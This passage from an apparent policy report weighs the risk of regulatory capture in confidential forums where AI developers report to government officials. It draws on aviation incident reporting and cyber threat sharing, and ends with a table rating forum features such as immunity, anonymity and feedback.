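The forum features that make developers comfortable reporting could also encourage regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Officials who meet the same few companies every month may come to see problems as the companies do, and if the meetings are confidential, outsiders will not notice. The companies also supply much of the information officials use to judge them.

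Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, raised a related concern when the Commerce Department reorganised the institute and made it industry's main point of contact. She argued that this moved the institute away from its earlier mission, which also included working with academics and civil society. Her main examples are bias and discrimination, and she does not claim that the institute has been lenient about any company's test results. But if only developers have regular access to officials, the officials will hear much more about the drawbacks of delaying a release than about the dangers of going ahead with it.

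Some defenders of pilots' immunity in the 1979 fight had their own interests in keeping it. The chairman of the advisory committee also led the business aircraft association, and the unions were protecting members who might otherwise have lost their licences. But a safety consultant for the Aviation Consumer Action Project, a consumer group, also defended immunity, because he thought studying the causes of human error would prevent more accidents than punishing people for it.

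He also suspected that the FAA wanted to weaken a system that might cast doubt on its policies. NASA had by then produced a report that contradicted the FAA's projections about near misses. An independent recipient can therefore make capture less likely, since it has no policies of its own to defend and can publish what it finds. Support from a consumer group's staff made the case for immunity more credible than the industry could have made it alone, which is a good reason for an AI forum to include people without a commercial interest.

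The aviation system also left the FAA's enforcement powers mostly intact. The agency can still investigate a violation it learns about elsewhere, and crimes and accidents get no protection. Similarly, an AI forum could give developers a safe place to talk while officials still test models themselves and remain free to act on what they find. The danger is greater if the forum becomes the government's only source of information, because officials who press a developer too hard could then learn nothing more about its models.

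Some security executives want more accountability built into voluntary schemes from the start. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*, Diana Kelley of Noma Security said that software flaw reporting matured once companies added deadlines, safe-harbour terms and clear ways to submit reports. Rajeev Gupta of the insurer Cowbell doubted that the government could oversee frontier models on its own and suggested a public-private body funded by AI companies and backed by regulatory authority. Such a body could afford good testers, but its dependence on the companies' money might make it easier to capture, and its power over them might make them less willing to confide in it.

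The capture objection is strongest against secrecy about who attends the meetings and what comes of them. A forum can keep individual remarks confidential and still publish its membership, the subjects it discussed and how often officials asked for changes. The objection is much weaker against useful feedback, which barely reduces accountability.

The table rates the evidence from the fields where people have tried each feature. For AI developers, all of it is indirect.

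| Feature | Fear it addresses | Strength of the evidence | Cost to accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient separate from the enforcer | Officials will use the report to punish the reporter | Fairly strong: reports rose about tenfold after NASA took over, though other terms also changed | Findings may be slower to reach officials who can act |
| Limited immunity | Coming forward will lead to a penalty | Fairly strong for pilots, but liability protection did not keep companies in cyber sharing | Some people who broke the rules escape a penalty |
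| Removal of names | The press, an employer or a competitor will identify the reporter | Moderate for pilots, weak where there are few possible reporters | Officials cannot easily check a report or follow it up |
| Useful feedback | Reporting is wasted effort | Moderate: NASA's alerts led to changes, and cyber sharing declined after complaints about quality | Very low |
| Small, stable membership | Strangers will leak or misuse what they hear | Weak: expert advice, which leaves open how often members should change | Officials may grow too close to companies, and critics are left out |
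| Regular meetings | Officials will change the rules without warning | Weak: mainly NASA's own account | Companies get more chances to lobby |
| Rule against attribution | Someone will quote the speaker | Weak: expert advice only | Outsiders cannot hold a company to what it said |
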